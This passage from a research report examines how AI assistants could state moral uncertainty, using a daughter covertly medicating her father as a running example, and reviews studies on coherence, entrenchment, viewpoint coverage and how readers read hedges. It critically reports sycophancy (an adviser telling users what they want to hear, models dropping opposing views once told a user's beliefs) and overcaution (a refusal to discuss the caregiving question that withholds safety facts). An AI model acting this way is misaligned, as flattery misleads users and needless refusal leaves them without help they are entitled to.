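The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that credences which break the rules of probability can always be replaced by others that are more accurate, whichever answer is right. Evaluators can therefore penalise credences that break these rules without knowing the right answer, as long as there is one.

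Checking for coherence can also reveal that a model has mixed up its factual and moral doubts. In the earlier example, an 80% chance that the medicine works and 70% confidence that hiding it is permissible if it works gave an overall confidence of 56%. A model whose 70% already included its doubt about the medicine would probably give 70% as its overall confidence too, instead of 56%.

Some evidence suggests that coherence carries moral information. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used an algorithm that searches, without human labels, for the set of moral labels that is most consistent according to a model. These labels scored higher on two benchmarks than the answers of untuned models and chatbots, and training on them worked at least as well as training on human labels. But people wrote the benchmarks' answer keys, so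 the result shows that coherent labels resemble common opinion. The labels are also verdicts with no degree of confidence attached.

Coherence is a minimum standard. Someone with repugnant moral views can hold them with perfectly consistent probabilities.

### Stability under rewording and new arguments

A model's moral confidence shouldn't depend on irrelevant wording, although the framing studies show that its verdicts often do. A fair score has to allow for how often the model's verdicts change even when the text is identical. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, trivial edits changed 7.3% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 8.2% of DeepSeek V3's. Over three runs on identical text, GPT-4.1's verdicts were inconsistent on 3.9% of the stories and DeepSeek V3's on 13.4%, so the edits seem to have affected GPT-4.1 more.

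New arguments are harder to handle, because a good argument should change a model's confidence. What a rational person can't do is predict which way her mind will change. If she expects to be more confident tomorrow, she already has a reason to be more confident today. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this principle into a measurement. They recorded a model's belief *b* before a step of reasoning and the change Δ*b* after it, then fitted the line

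Δ*b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the line doesn't explain. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. At zero, the starting belief tells an observer nothing about the change. If the slope is positive, beliefs that start high tend to rise further and beliefs that start low tend to fall further. A model that goes from 0.8 to 0.85 on one question and from 0.2 to 0.15 on another has a slope of 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17. He and colleagues call this pattern entrenchment.

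The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, and value-laden opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. When models reasoned step by step, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question had a positive slope, which indicates entrenchment. The average slope was 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on papers and 0.103 on forum opinions. Telling the models to think critically reduced entrenchment on forecasts but not on papers or forum opinions.

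More entrenched reasoning was also associated with worse Brier scores on the forecasts, which suggests that the slope measures a real fault. Nobody can check this link on moral questions. Some of the slope may come from writing style, because an essay that opens with both sides and closes with a verdict will sound more confident at the end even if the writer's opinion never changed.

A model that never changed its mind would get the ideal score, a slope of zero, so evaluators would also have to check that good arguments change its confidence. In the hidden medicine case, they might add that the father once asked his daughter to do whatever it took to keep him well. But deciding whether this should make the deception more acceptable, and by how much, requires the kind of moral judgment they were trying to avoid.

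Evaluators can also grade the reasoning itself. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) argue that an artificial moral assistant should first turn an abstract value, such as honesty, into a precept for the situation, then check the likely consequences of each action against that precept. The open models they tested varied widely and were weakest at abductive reasoning, which looks for the most plausible explanation rather than a guaranteed conclusion. Their benchmark doesn't score confidence, but its two steps would help to separate moral doubt about what honesty requires here from factual doubt about what will happen if the daughter hides the tablet.

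### Coverage of the reasonable views

An assistant can express moral uncertainty without numbers by setting out the views that a reasonable person might hold. Researchers call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as acceptable in public debate. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, score an answer by the share of those views it covers:

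coverage = views represented in the answer / views in the window.

The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and used 60 questions. Each participant wrote an opinion on three of the questions, voted on other people's opinions, and rated how well the answers of eight models represented their own view. The researchers used the votes to sort participants into groups with similar opinions. A model covered a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

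This procedure found six views on whether the government should tighten gun control. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them and scored 0.33. Its score rose to 0.66 when each view was weighted by its share of supporters, because about 66% of participants held one or the other of those two views. The other seven models covered none of the six.

The eight models averaged 0.39 over all 60 questions. A model whose answers each covered exactly one view would have scored 0.17, and the pooled best answers of all eight models would have scored 0.69. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also scored three newer models on the 15 political questions, using ratings predicted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Grok-4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, so the newer models weren't clearly better.

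Coverage can also depend on what the user reveals. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real online discussions. The models covered fewer of those claims when given the user's beliefs. If the daughter mentions that she sees nothing wrong with hiding the tablets, the assistant may leave out the case against it, even though she needs to hear it more than someone who already has doubts.

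Developers can train for coverage directly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained this way beat both prompting and an earlier method that combined several models. Its main checks used a program to judge whether a passage implies a listed view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had tried that approach and dropped it because it failed on longer texts, so it is less clear whether people would feel represented by the trained model's answers.

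Someone must also decide which views are reasonable. Poole-Dayan and colleagues define a view as reasonable if it has suggestive but inconclusive evidence or the support of a large part of the population. In practice, their method counts every opinion group it finds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the window the benchmark measures depends on who judges which views are reasonable. Opinion also shifts, so a window based on opinion in 1958 would barely include approval of interracial marriage, which most Americans now express.

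A more basic limitation is that coverage doesn't measure how uncertain the model is. An answer that sets out four views can get full marks whether the model finds them equally plausible or is 95% sure of one. Coverage also doesn't distinguish factual from moral disagreement. The 60 questions include "Are there aliens?" and "Does social media cause harm to young people?", which are at least partly factual. An answer could cover every view on social media without making clear whether people disagree about its effects or about how much freedom children should have.

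### What a forced choice leaves out

Any score based on people's verdicts depends on which answers they may give, and evaluators usually offer two. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) mathematically model the information lost by offering only two answers. In their model, a person has several priorities, each of which may pull her towards one option or the other. The total is the combined strength of all the pulls, and the net is what remains after opposite pulls cancel. She is indifferent if the total is small, and in conflict if the total is large but the net is small.

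The values in the next table are invented. A total below 0.25 counts as indifference, and a net below a quarter of the total counts as conflict.

| Choice | Pull of safety | Pull of honesty | Total | Net | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the tablet or leave it out | +0.50 | −0.45 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Use yoghurt or jam | +0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Indifference |
| Offer a liquid he accepts or hide the tablet | +0.10 | +0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Decided |

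Standard methods for learning from comparisons use only the net figure, so they treat deciding whether to hide the tablet and choosing between yoghurt and jam almost alike. In both cases, a person forced to pick would seem to choose at random.

Flanigan and Si simulated people with five priorities and had an algorithm estimate the weight of each priority from forced choices. They tried three ways of settling undecided cases: tossing a coin, following the strongest priority that could decide the case, and favouring the option most like oneself. The estimated weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Decisions based on those weights lost an average of 0.5% to 2.6% of what was at stake, but the worst single decision lost between 17% and 39%.

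The algorithm learned much faster when the simulated people could report indecision. In one setting, its error after 100 questions was 0.014, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 when people had to choose, even if they chose exactly as the algorithm assumed, and 0.34 when the algorithm discarded the undecided cases.

Separating conflict from indifference barely sped up learning, but it would matter more to the daughter. Hearing "it hardly matters which you choose" would give her a reason to stop worrying, unlike hearing "you will lose something important either way."

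Simulated people report their indecision almost perfectly, whereas real people might claim to be undecided to save effort. Still, real people do seem to be undecided sometimes. Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision, such as arguing back and forth, in 18 of the 20 interviews they examined, in which people chose between kidney patients.

People can't express some priorities through single comparisons. For example, a care home manager may want to share staff time equally among the residents. She can't express that priority by choosing which of two residents should get an hour this afternoon, because the answer depends on who got help yesterday. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of such comparisons can reveal the weight of the most extreme priorities of this kind.

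A pair of options can also leave out the best one. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas, a compromise and an action that changed the terms of the conflict. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time. An even split over the original pair may therefore mean that a panel dislikes both options, in which case a model that reported 50% moral confidence would misdescribe the panel's view. A panel judging the hidden medicine case should at least be able to answer "I'm torn", "it doesn't matter" and "ask the doctor whether he still needs it".

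### A test with four versions of each dilemma

None of these standards directly tests whether an assistant separates its factual doubts from its moral ones. The test below is new to this report, and nobody has run it. It builds on the earlier suggestion to adapt Theisen and Germar's two-by-two design for models.

Evaluators write four versions of each dilemma. In every version of this one, the daughter asks whether she may put the tablet in her father's yoghurt.

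| | Values aligned | Values in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts clear** | Large trials show that the tablet prevents strokes. He has asked for it in yoghurt because he can't swallow it whole. | Large trials show that the tablet prevents strokes. He refuses it every day. |
| **Facts unclear** | The trials are small and contradict one another. He has asked for it in yoghurt. | The trials are small and contradict one another. He refuses it every day. |

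The model answers each version in its own words. Readers who don't know which version it was answering then give the answer two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it hedges about the facts and one for how strongly it hedges about what is right. Evaluators repeat this with a few hundred dilemmas and several wordings of each.

Changing the facts without changing the values is difficult. *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making* describes a well-known example. Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but far fewer approve of pushing someone off a footbridge to save the five. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so the cases evidently raise different moral questions. Evaluators should therefore have people rate the four versions first, to confirm that each change mainly affects what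 it was meant to affect.

Here are invented results for three models. The first figure in each cell is the factual hedge and the second is the moral hedge.

| Version | Separates its doubts | Always hedges | Hedges when a case looks hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts clear, values aligned | 1 and 1 | 6 and 6 | 1 and 1 |
| Facts unclear, values aligned | 7 and 1 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| Facts clear, values in conflict | 1 and 7 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
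| Facts unclear, values in conflict | 7 and 7 | 6 and 6 | 7 and 7 |

The model that separates its doubts raises its moral hedge by six points when values conflict and not at all when facts are unclear. The model that hedges when a case looks hard raises its moral hedge by five points with either change, so the daughter can learn from the hedge only that her question is difficult. The model that always hedges shows no spillover from facts to values, because its hedges never change. It would get a perfect score if evaluators counted only spillover, so they also need to report how much a value conflict raises the moral hedge.

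#### How much spillover to allow

Unclear facts can reasonably have some effect on the moral hedge. In Theisen and Germar's experiment, unclear information raised people's moral uncertainty too, and some of the increase was probably real doubt about how to act without knowing the facts. Training a model towards zero effect would teach it to leave this doubt out, because it could not reach zero otherwise.

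People's own spillover is therefore a fairer baseline, if they rate the same dilemmas on the same scales. It shouldn't be a target, because some of it may come from a general feeling of difficulty that affects every answer. A model with less spillover than people should lose marks only if it ignores the question of how to act on uncertain evidence. If the model states its moral confidence on the assumption that the medicine works, that question no longer applies, and spillover should be close to zero.

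#### What a good result would leave open

The test measures whether hedges change, but not whether they are the right size. A model could separate moral from factual uncertainty perfectly whether its moral hedge rises from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 9, and it might still reach a bad verdict.

A model could also pass by reacting to words such as "refuses". Evaluators can check for this by adding cases in which the word is a poor guide to moral uncertainty. In one, the father refuses a tablet that his doctor cancelled last week, so his daughter has no reason to give it to him. In another, he takes the tablet willingly, but only because she has told him it is a vitamin. A model that relies on the word would express moral uncertainty about the first case but not the second.

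The people who write the dilemmas decide what counts as a value conflict, so the test cannot settle that either. Someone who thinks a refusal is always final, even from a man who no longer understands what he is refusing, would see no conflict in the right-hand column and mark down any model that hedged there.

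## How readers take factual and moral hedges

An assistant might separate its factual and moral doubts perfectly and still mislead a reader who takes its hedges to mean something it didn't intend. Researchers can test how people read factual hedges by giving them questions with known answers and checking whether the hedge helps them answer correctly. Moral hedges are harder to study because nobody can mark the reader's final decision right or wrong.

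### "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. All of them could look things up, and three of the four groups could also see answers from a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong. One of the three groups saw only answers without hedges. In the other two, half the answers, chosen at random, opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems").

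| | Plain answers | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

The group that saw "I'm not sure, but" differed significantly from the plain group on all four measures, while the group that saw "It's not clear, but" did not differ significantly on any. Neither hedge changed how competent or honest people thought the system was.

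The impersonal hedge looks stronger in comparisons of hedged and unhedged answers within a group. "It's not clear, but" cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%, while "I'm not sure, but" cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system, while "It's not clear" made them warier of the hedged answer. That would fit the drop in willingness to use the system, which occurred only with the first-person hedge. If so, the impersonal hedge helps readers more in deciding which answer to check.

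More readers said they had searched the internet when the answer had a first-person hedge (34.1%) than when it had no hedge (23.0%). With both hedges, fewer readers said they had based their final answer on the AI's.

The improvement in accuracy is harder to generalise, because it depends on how often the system is wrong. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was correct. In an exploratory analysis, they looked separately at the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong.

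| | Final answers correct without the hedge | With the hedge | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but", AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 |
| "I'm not sure, but", AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 |
| "It's not clear, but", AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 |
| "It's not clear, but", AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 |

If a system is right with probability *r*, adding "I'm not sure, but" to its answers at random changes its users' accuracy by (1 − *r*) × 8.4 − *r* × 3.0 points. Users become more accurate when the system is right half the time, as in the experiment, but the gain falls to zero at *r* = 0.74. For "It's not clear, but", it falls to zero at about 0.57. If an assistant were right 90% of the time, adding "I'm not sure, but" at random would make its users about two points less accurate. These are rough estimates, but they show why an accurate assistant has to reserve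 its hedges for the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Where readers think the doubt lies

Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why they thought the system expressed uncertainty. Most (102) said it could not answer that particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. Ten thought the question itself was hard. A few suspected the system wanted to avoid liability or to appear more thoughtful than it was.

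The wording of the hedge affected how readers explained the doubt. Of those who read "It's not clear, but", 51.5% attributed the doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, and 7.4% attributed it to the AI's limitations. Of those who read "I'm not sure, but", the figures were 41.3% and 20.7%.

The same choice of words could matter more for a moral hedge. "I'm not sure it's right to trick him" might suggest that the assistant lacks something and the daughter could try a better assistant, which is misleading if the question has divided ethicists for decades. "It isn't clear that it's right to trick him" suggests that any adviser would struggle, which is misleading if most thoughtful people find the case easy and only the assistant is torn. An assistant that knows which situation applies could say so, for example, "People who have thought hard about this disagree, and I can't settle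 it either."

### Learning how far to trust a hedge

In the earlier part of the experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable*, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of hedged answers. To follow readers over a longer period, Zhou and colleagues then recruited 25 new people for each of three versions of a game. In every round, an AI agent named Marvin suggested a country's capital, with or without a hedge. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for choosing to look it up. After each round they learned how they had done.

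When Marvin was emphatic only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, players soon learned the pattern and made the right choice 97% of the time over 50 rounds. In another version, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds and never again. Players averaged 76% in the early rounds and rose only to 86% in the later ones. They also began to rely on some hedged answers (9%), even though every hedged answer was wrong. In the third version, Marvin hedged five right answers early on, and players averaged 66% at first but 98% afterwards.

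Overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than excessive caution. The groups were small, and the researchers dropped the worst-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying, which may make the learning look easier than it is. Marvin used phrases that models produced in 2023. Players learned how far to trust the hedges because someone told them the right answer after every round.

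The daughter gets some feedback of this kind about facts. If an assistant tells her that a tablet will probably make her father drowsy, she can see whether it does, and after many such predictions she will know roughly how often the assistant is right when it says "probably". If it tells her that hiding the tablet is probably permissible, nothing she sees later will correct her reading of the word. She may carry over what she has learned from its factual statements. If the assistant is well calibrated about side effects, she could then trust its moral judgments more than she has reason to.

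Zhou and colleagues found that, even on factual questions, people varied greatly in how far they relied on phrases that fell between certainty and doubt. Many honest moral statements would fall in that range, since an assistant will often lean one way without being sure.

### What readers think the model knows

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared the internal confidence of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o with readers' estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. Readers who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made readers more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, readers' estimates became more accurate.

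The effect of length on readers' confidence is a problem for an assistant that states factual and moral doubt separately, because doing so takes more words. A careful paragraph about the evidence and the ethics might leave the daughter more confident in the verdict than a short answer would, even though the paragraph expresses more doubt.

Readers also have to turn words into rough probabilities. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem, Kelly and colleagues asked people and ten language models what probability another speaker meant by phrases such as "probably". Most of the models gave numbers similar to people's. But a model's own estimate of whether the statement was true affected its numbers more than people's estimates affected theirs, even though the task was to judge the speaker's confidence.

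This bias matters when a model stands in for human readers, as it did when Band and colleagues trained an assistant on simulated forecasts. If the bias extends to moral statements, a model that already rates the deception as wrong might read "it's probably wrong" as more confident than a person would. People would need to check the model's readings, particularly on questions where it strongly favors one answer.

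### Raters and hedged text

The raters who shape an assistant's tone also show a mild dislike of hedges when they compare two texts directly. Zhou and colleagues examined several public collections of human preferences, including comparisons of web-based answers, ratings of summaries, and Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless replies. Raters chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Emphatic text did slightly worse than plain text, so raters seem to dislike doubt rather than enjoy certainty.

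These counts don't distinguish factual hedges from moral ones, so they can't show whether raters are more tolerant of hedging when the question is moral. They do show that what people prefer can conflict with what helps them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, "I'm not sure, but" made people more accurate but less willing to use the system, so a developer who cared mainly about keeping users would have a reason to remove the phrase.

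### How far moral advice moves people

A moral hedge matters most when people would otherwise follow the advice, and experiments suggest that they often would. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) found that ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes argued against it. They then showed participants one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley problem. The advice influenced participants even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated how much.

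That last result makes it harder to rely on users to discount a confident moral answer. Someone who thinks she would have reached the same conclusion anyway has no reason to look at the advice more critically.

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, compared AI advice with human advice in four studies.

| Study | What people faced | Effect of the advice |
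|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone for a greater good | Advice to respect a duty increased such choices, while advice to do the most good had little effect |
| 2 | Twenty everyday dilemmas involving people close to them or strangers | Altruistic and selfish advice both changed decisions |
| 3 | Advice from an AI and a person at the same time | People mostly followed advice that agreed, and otherwise went by its content and how helpful it seemed |
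| 4 | Advice after they had already decided | People changed their minds much more when the advice opposed their first choice |

None of the four studies found a meaningful difference between AI and human advisers. Wolff concludes that people use moral advice to save effort, whoever gives it. If so, a hedge at the end of a long answer may have little effect, because a reader who wants to save effort will look for the recommendation. The daughter would be more likely to notice the doubt if the assistant put it in the same sentence as the recommendation: "I'd lean towards hiding it, but I'm quite unsure whether that's fair to him."

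Advice may also change what people say more than what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chatted live with a human or an AI adviser before making a decision about helping others, with real incentives. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed their behaviour. Most of the other evidence comes from imagined dilemmas, where changing one's answer has no real consequences. The daughter's decision is real, but unlike the participants, she asked for help with it.

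### Advisers with a fixed moral outlook

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated conversations can change a person's general moral leanings. The researchers built two advisers from GPT-4o, one that argued from rules and duties and one from consequences. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the advisers, for about two and a half exchanges on average, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

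To measure the leanings, Lyu and colleagues used a method called process dissociation. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so a concern for duty and a concern for consequences pull in opposite directions. In the other ten, a similar act brings a smaller benefit, and both concerns count against it. If *R*₁ is the share of acts a person rejects when the benefit is large and *R*₂ is the share she rejects when it is small, the two leanings are

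*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₁ and *D* = *R*₁ / (1 − *U*).

*U* measures how much the size of the benefit affects a person's judgment, and *D* measures how firmly the person rejects harm when the size of the benefit doesn't affect that judgment. Someone who rejects five of the ten acts with a large benefit and nine of the ten with a small one has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 0.83.

Each adviser strengthened the leaning that matched its own outlook and barely changed the other. The next table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

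| | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards duty (*D*) | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Leaning towards consequences (*U*) | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Within the groups, only the leaning towards duty faded by a statistically significant amount, and it was still well above its starting level. Lyu and colleagues infer that people had internalised the arguments. Some may instead have remembered their earlier decisions, since they saw the same 20 dilemmas again after only two weeks. New dilemmas at the final stage would have distinguished the two explanations better.

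A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a group with no adviser and then asked everyone about 11 proposed policies, including compulsory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Compared with that group, people who had talked to the duty-based adviser leaned more towards duty, and this shift was associated with less support for the policies. The consequence-based adviser also shifted people's leanings, but had no consistent effect on their policy views. The researchers had predicted this, because people who agree that consequences matter can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be. The evidence for the link to policy views is weaker than the evidence for the shift in moral leanings, because it rests on a statistical estimate of how much of the change in policy views was due to that shift.

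Advice based on consequences influenced people in Lyu and colleagues' experiments but had little effect on responses to sacrificial dilemmas in Wolff's first study. The format may explain the difference, since Lyu and colleagues' participants could question the adviser and hear it argue the same way 20 times. If so, a single confident answer to the daughter may matter less than whether an assistant always resolves the conflict between honesty and safety the same way.

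Process dissociation doesn't show whether people became surer of their moral views. As Theisen points out, such measures don't separate how certain a person is about a moral reason from how important she thinks it is. A participant who moved towards duty might have become more confident that duties exist or started giving them more weight. Both advisers also argued for a settled outlook, so the experiments don't show whether a hedge would have reduced their influence.

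### What people take moral doubt to be about

Even a noticeable moral hedge will fail if readers misunderstand what the doubt is about. Theisen ran two studies, with 182 and 183 people recruited mainly through German universities. He asked them to imagine someone uncertain about a moral question, such as whether a state may limit immigration, and to choose the best description of that uncertainty.

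| What the person is unsure about | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Their own view | 22.9% | 37.7% |
| The view their culture or society accepts | 22.1% | 33.8% |
| The objectively correct answer | 20.2% | 11.8% |
| Nothing of this kind; they have conflicting feelings or attitudes | 34.8% | 16.6% |

The share of participants choosing "conflicting feelings" halved after Theisen reworded the options. In the first study, someone who believed that moral questions have correct answers could still choose that option, because people who are unsure of an answer often have mixed feelings. Theisen ruled this out in the second study by stating in the option that the uncertainty was not about which answer was correct. The percentages therefore depend on the wording, but in both studies only a minority thought the doubt was about an objective moral fact. The participants were mostly young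 and well educated, and people elsewhere may answer differently.

Theisen also asked participants what they would do about such a doubt if it were their own. In the second study, 35.6% would reflect on their own views, 33.3% would listen to experts, such as scientists or philosophers, 19.0% would listen to opinions from society and 8.9% would follow their intuition. Only 3.2% thought that the uncertainty couldn't be deliberately reduced. So people generally think they can reduce a moral doubt, but they disagree about how. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, nearly everyone who wanted to check a medical answer could do so by looking for better information.

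Suppose an assistant tells the daughter that hiding the tablets is "70% likely to be wrong". Theisen didn't test percentages, but his results suggest that readers would interpret this one differently. Someone who thinks moral doubt is about what society accepts might take it as an estimate of public opinion, or even as a report that 70% of people object. Someone who thinks it is about the speaker's own view might conclude that the assistant hasn't settled on one. Someone who thinks it means mixed feelings might wonder what the number measures. If the figure came from how consistently the model reaches the verdict, none of these readers would have understood it as intended.

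The phrase also has a simpler ambiguity, because a reader might think the recommendation the assistant just made is 70% likely to be wrong.

The participants were also interpreting a person's doubt. People have a culture and opinions of their own, and it is less clear what either would be for an AI assistant.

A plain statement of which moral reasons seem stronger makes sense even to readers who would interpret a percentage differently, and it avoids most of the problems with percentages. It is less precise, but a reader who doesn't know what a percentage measures can't use the extra precision. If the assistant means to report public opinion, it should say, "Most people would probably object."

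Delacroix et al. (2025) give another reason not to reduce every doubt to a number. They argue that some uncertainties in professional work are interpretive, and that expressing them well depends on changing professional norms, context and ethical frameworks, which a system's designers can't fix in advance. A score can then hide the part of the doubt that a professional would have found useful. The paper doesn't test this on readers, but its argument suits a case like covert medication, where two nurses could agree on every probability and still learn something from discussing what respect for the father requires.

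### Advisers that keep a question open

An assistant can express moral uncertainty through how it conducts a whole conversation, as well as through hedges. In *Staying with the Uncertainty*, Greco, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of doing this, which they call perspective-multiplying, tension-preserving and process-reflecting. A perspective-multiplying adviser might describe to the daughter how her father, his doctor and her brother would each see the trick. A tension-preserving adviser might keep both honesty and safety in view and decline to say which matters more, even though she wants it settled. A process-reflecting adviser might ask how she has been making the decision and what she has avoided thinking about.

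Greco and colleagues compared three advisers that expressed uncertainty with an ordinary one, a persuasive one and a sycophantic one, which tells users what they want to hear. Each user, a language model playing an assigned character, answered a questionnaire about an ethical dilemma, discussed the dilemma with an adviser and answered the questionnaire again. All six advisers produced recognisably different conversations. The three that expressed uncertainty did not differ in how much users revised their positions, but differed in the quality of the engagement they sustained.

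Changes of opinion may therefore be the wrong measure of whether a moral hedge has worked. If a daughter still intends to hide the tablets after the conversation but now understands what her father would object to, she has gained something that comparing her opinion before and after would not show.

It is unclear how far the results apply to people. Greco and colleagues found that no single model was the best stand-in for human users. Open models reproduced the ambiguity in human answers because their characters disagreed with one another, while closed models did so because each character hedged. A group of simulated users can therefore match the human average even if it is split into two confident camps and the people it represents are each torn, or the reverse. An adviser that keeps a question open might annoy people who are confident and help those who are torn. Declarative descriptions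 of the characters gave a better spread of initial opinions, and narrative descriptions gave more realistic changes of mind.

Real users also have limits that simulated users may lack. The daughter may be tired and need to give the next dose in an hour. Three more perspectives could then be less useful to her than a tentative recommendation with one clear reservation.

### One hedge or two

None of these experiments compares a single hedge covering both factual and moral doubt with separate hedges for each. Kim et al. and Zhou et al. tested doubt about facts, while the advisers in the experiments by Wolff and by Lyu et al. argued for one side.

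Researchers could make the comparison with two versions of the daughter's question. In the first, the assistant is 95% sure that the medicine prevents serious harm and 60% sure that, if it does, hiding it from him is acceptable. In the second, the two figures are swapped. The overall confidence is 57% in both, so an assistant that merges its doubts would say the same thing each time, "I'm only slightly inclined to think hiding the medicine is acceptable." An assistant that separates them would say in the first version, "The medicine almost certainly protects him, but I'm only slightly inclined to think that justifies tricking him." In the second it would say, "I'm only slightly inclined to think the medicine protects him, but if it does, hiding it is almost certainly acceptable."

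Each participant would read one answer and then say what they would do next, with options such as ringing the pharmacist or asking relatives what the father would have wanted. People who read the merged hedge can't tell which version they have, so their choices should be about the same in both. The separate hedges are useful if they lead more people to ask the relatives in the first version and more to ring the pharmacist in the second. This measure doesn't require knowing the right answer to the moral question, because it depends only on whether people seek help with the doubt the assistant has.

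The researchers should also ask how likely people think it is that the medicine works. If moral doubt about the deception lowers that estimate, readers are treating it as doubt about the facts, and the separate statements may need to be further apart or more explicit. A third group should read a merged hedge padded to the same length as the separate ones, since length alone can raise confidence. The hedges should be either all first-person or all impersonal, because Kim and colleagues' participants attributed the doubt differently depending on whether they read "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear".

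## Stating uncertainty, staying neutral or taking a stance

An assistant that is unsure whether the daughter may hide her father's medicine could tell her so. It could instead report what other people think, decline to take a side, call the matter subjective, or refuse to discuss it. These alternatives can all sound modest, but they give her very different information.

### Five answers to the daughter

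| Response | What the assistant might tell her |
|---|---|
| A view with a degree of confidence | "I lean towards thinking you may hide it, but I'm not very sure, because he has said no." |
| A report of disagreement | "Carers disagree about this. Some think his safety justifies the trick, and others would respect his refusal." |
| Neutrality | "I don't take sides on moral questions, but I can go through the considerations with you." |
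| Calling it subjective | "There's no right or wrong answer here. It depends on your own values." |
| Refusal | "I can't discuss giving someone medicine without their knowledge." |

If the assistant gives its view, the user learns which way it leans, roughly how strongly, and what makes it hesitate. This doesn't tell the user whether other people would agree, or whether the view comes from good reasons or an accident of training.

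When an assistant says that people disagree about a moral question, it makes a factual claim that a survey could check. Hearing this would help a user who had assumed that everyone would condemn her, but the claim would be just as true if the assistant thought one side was plainly mistaken.

Neutrality also hides what the assistant thinks. A doctor who won't tell her patients how she votes may already have made up her mind, and an assistant that doesn't take sides may likewise have a firm view or none. The daughter could easily take its silence to mean that the arguments on each side are about equally strong.

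"There's no right or wrong answer" is a confident claim about ethics that a moral realist would reject, though it may sound like the humblest of these replies. If the assistant suspects that the trick is wrong, it hides that suspicion by giving this answer. She may also conclude that all she has left to work out is what her own values are.

A refusal conceals the most from a woman who asks about hiding medicine. She can't tell whether the assistant disapproves, is unsure or is following a rule, and she may conclude that hiding medicine is always illegal, although NHS guidance allows it under strict conditions. She also misses the factual half of the answer, including the warning that some tablets are dangerous to crush, and she may crush one of them.

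Suppose the assistant's confidence that she may hide the tablet rose from 55% to 95%. It would have to reword its view, but it could leave the other four answers unchanged. Only the view stated with a degree of confidence expresses moral uncertainty. An assistant can combine such a view with a report of disagreement, as in "Carers disagree about this, and I lean slightly towards hiding it."

### OpenAI's rules on doubt and moral questions

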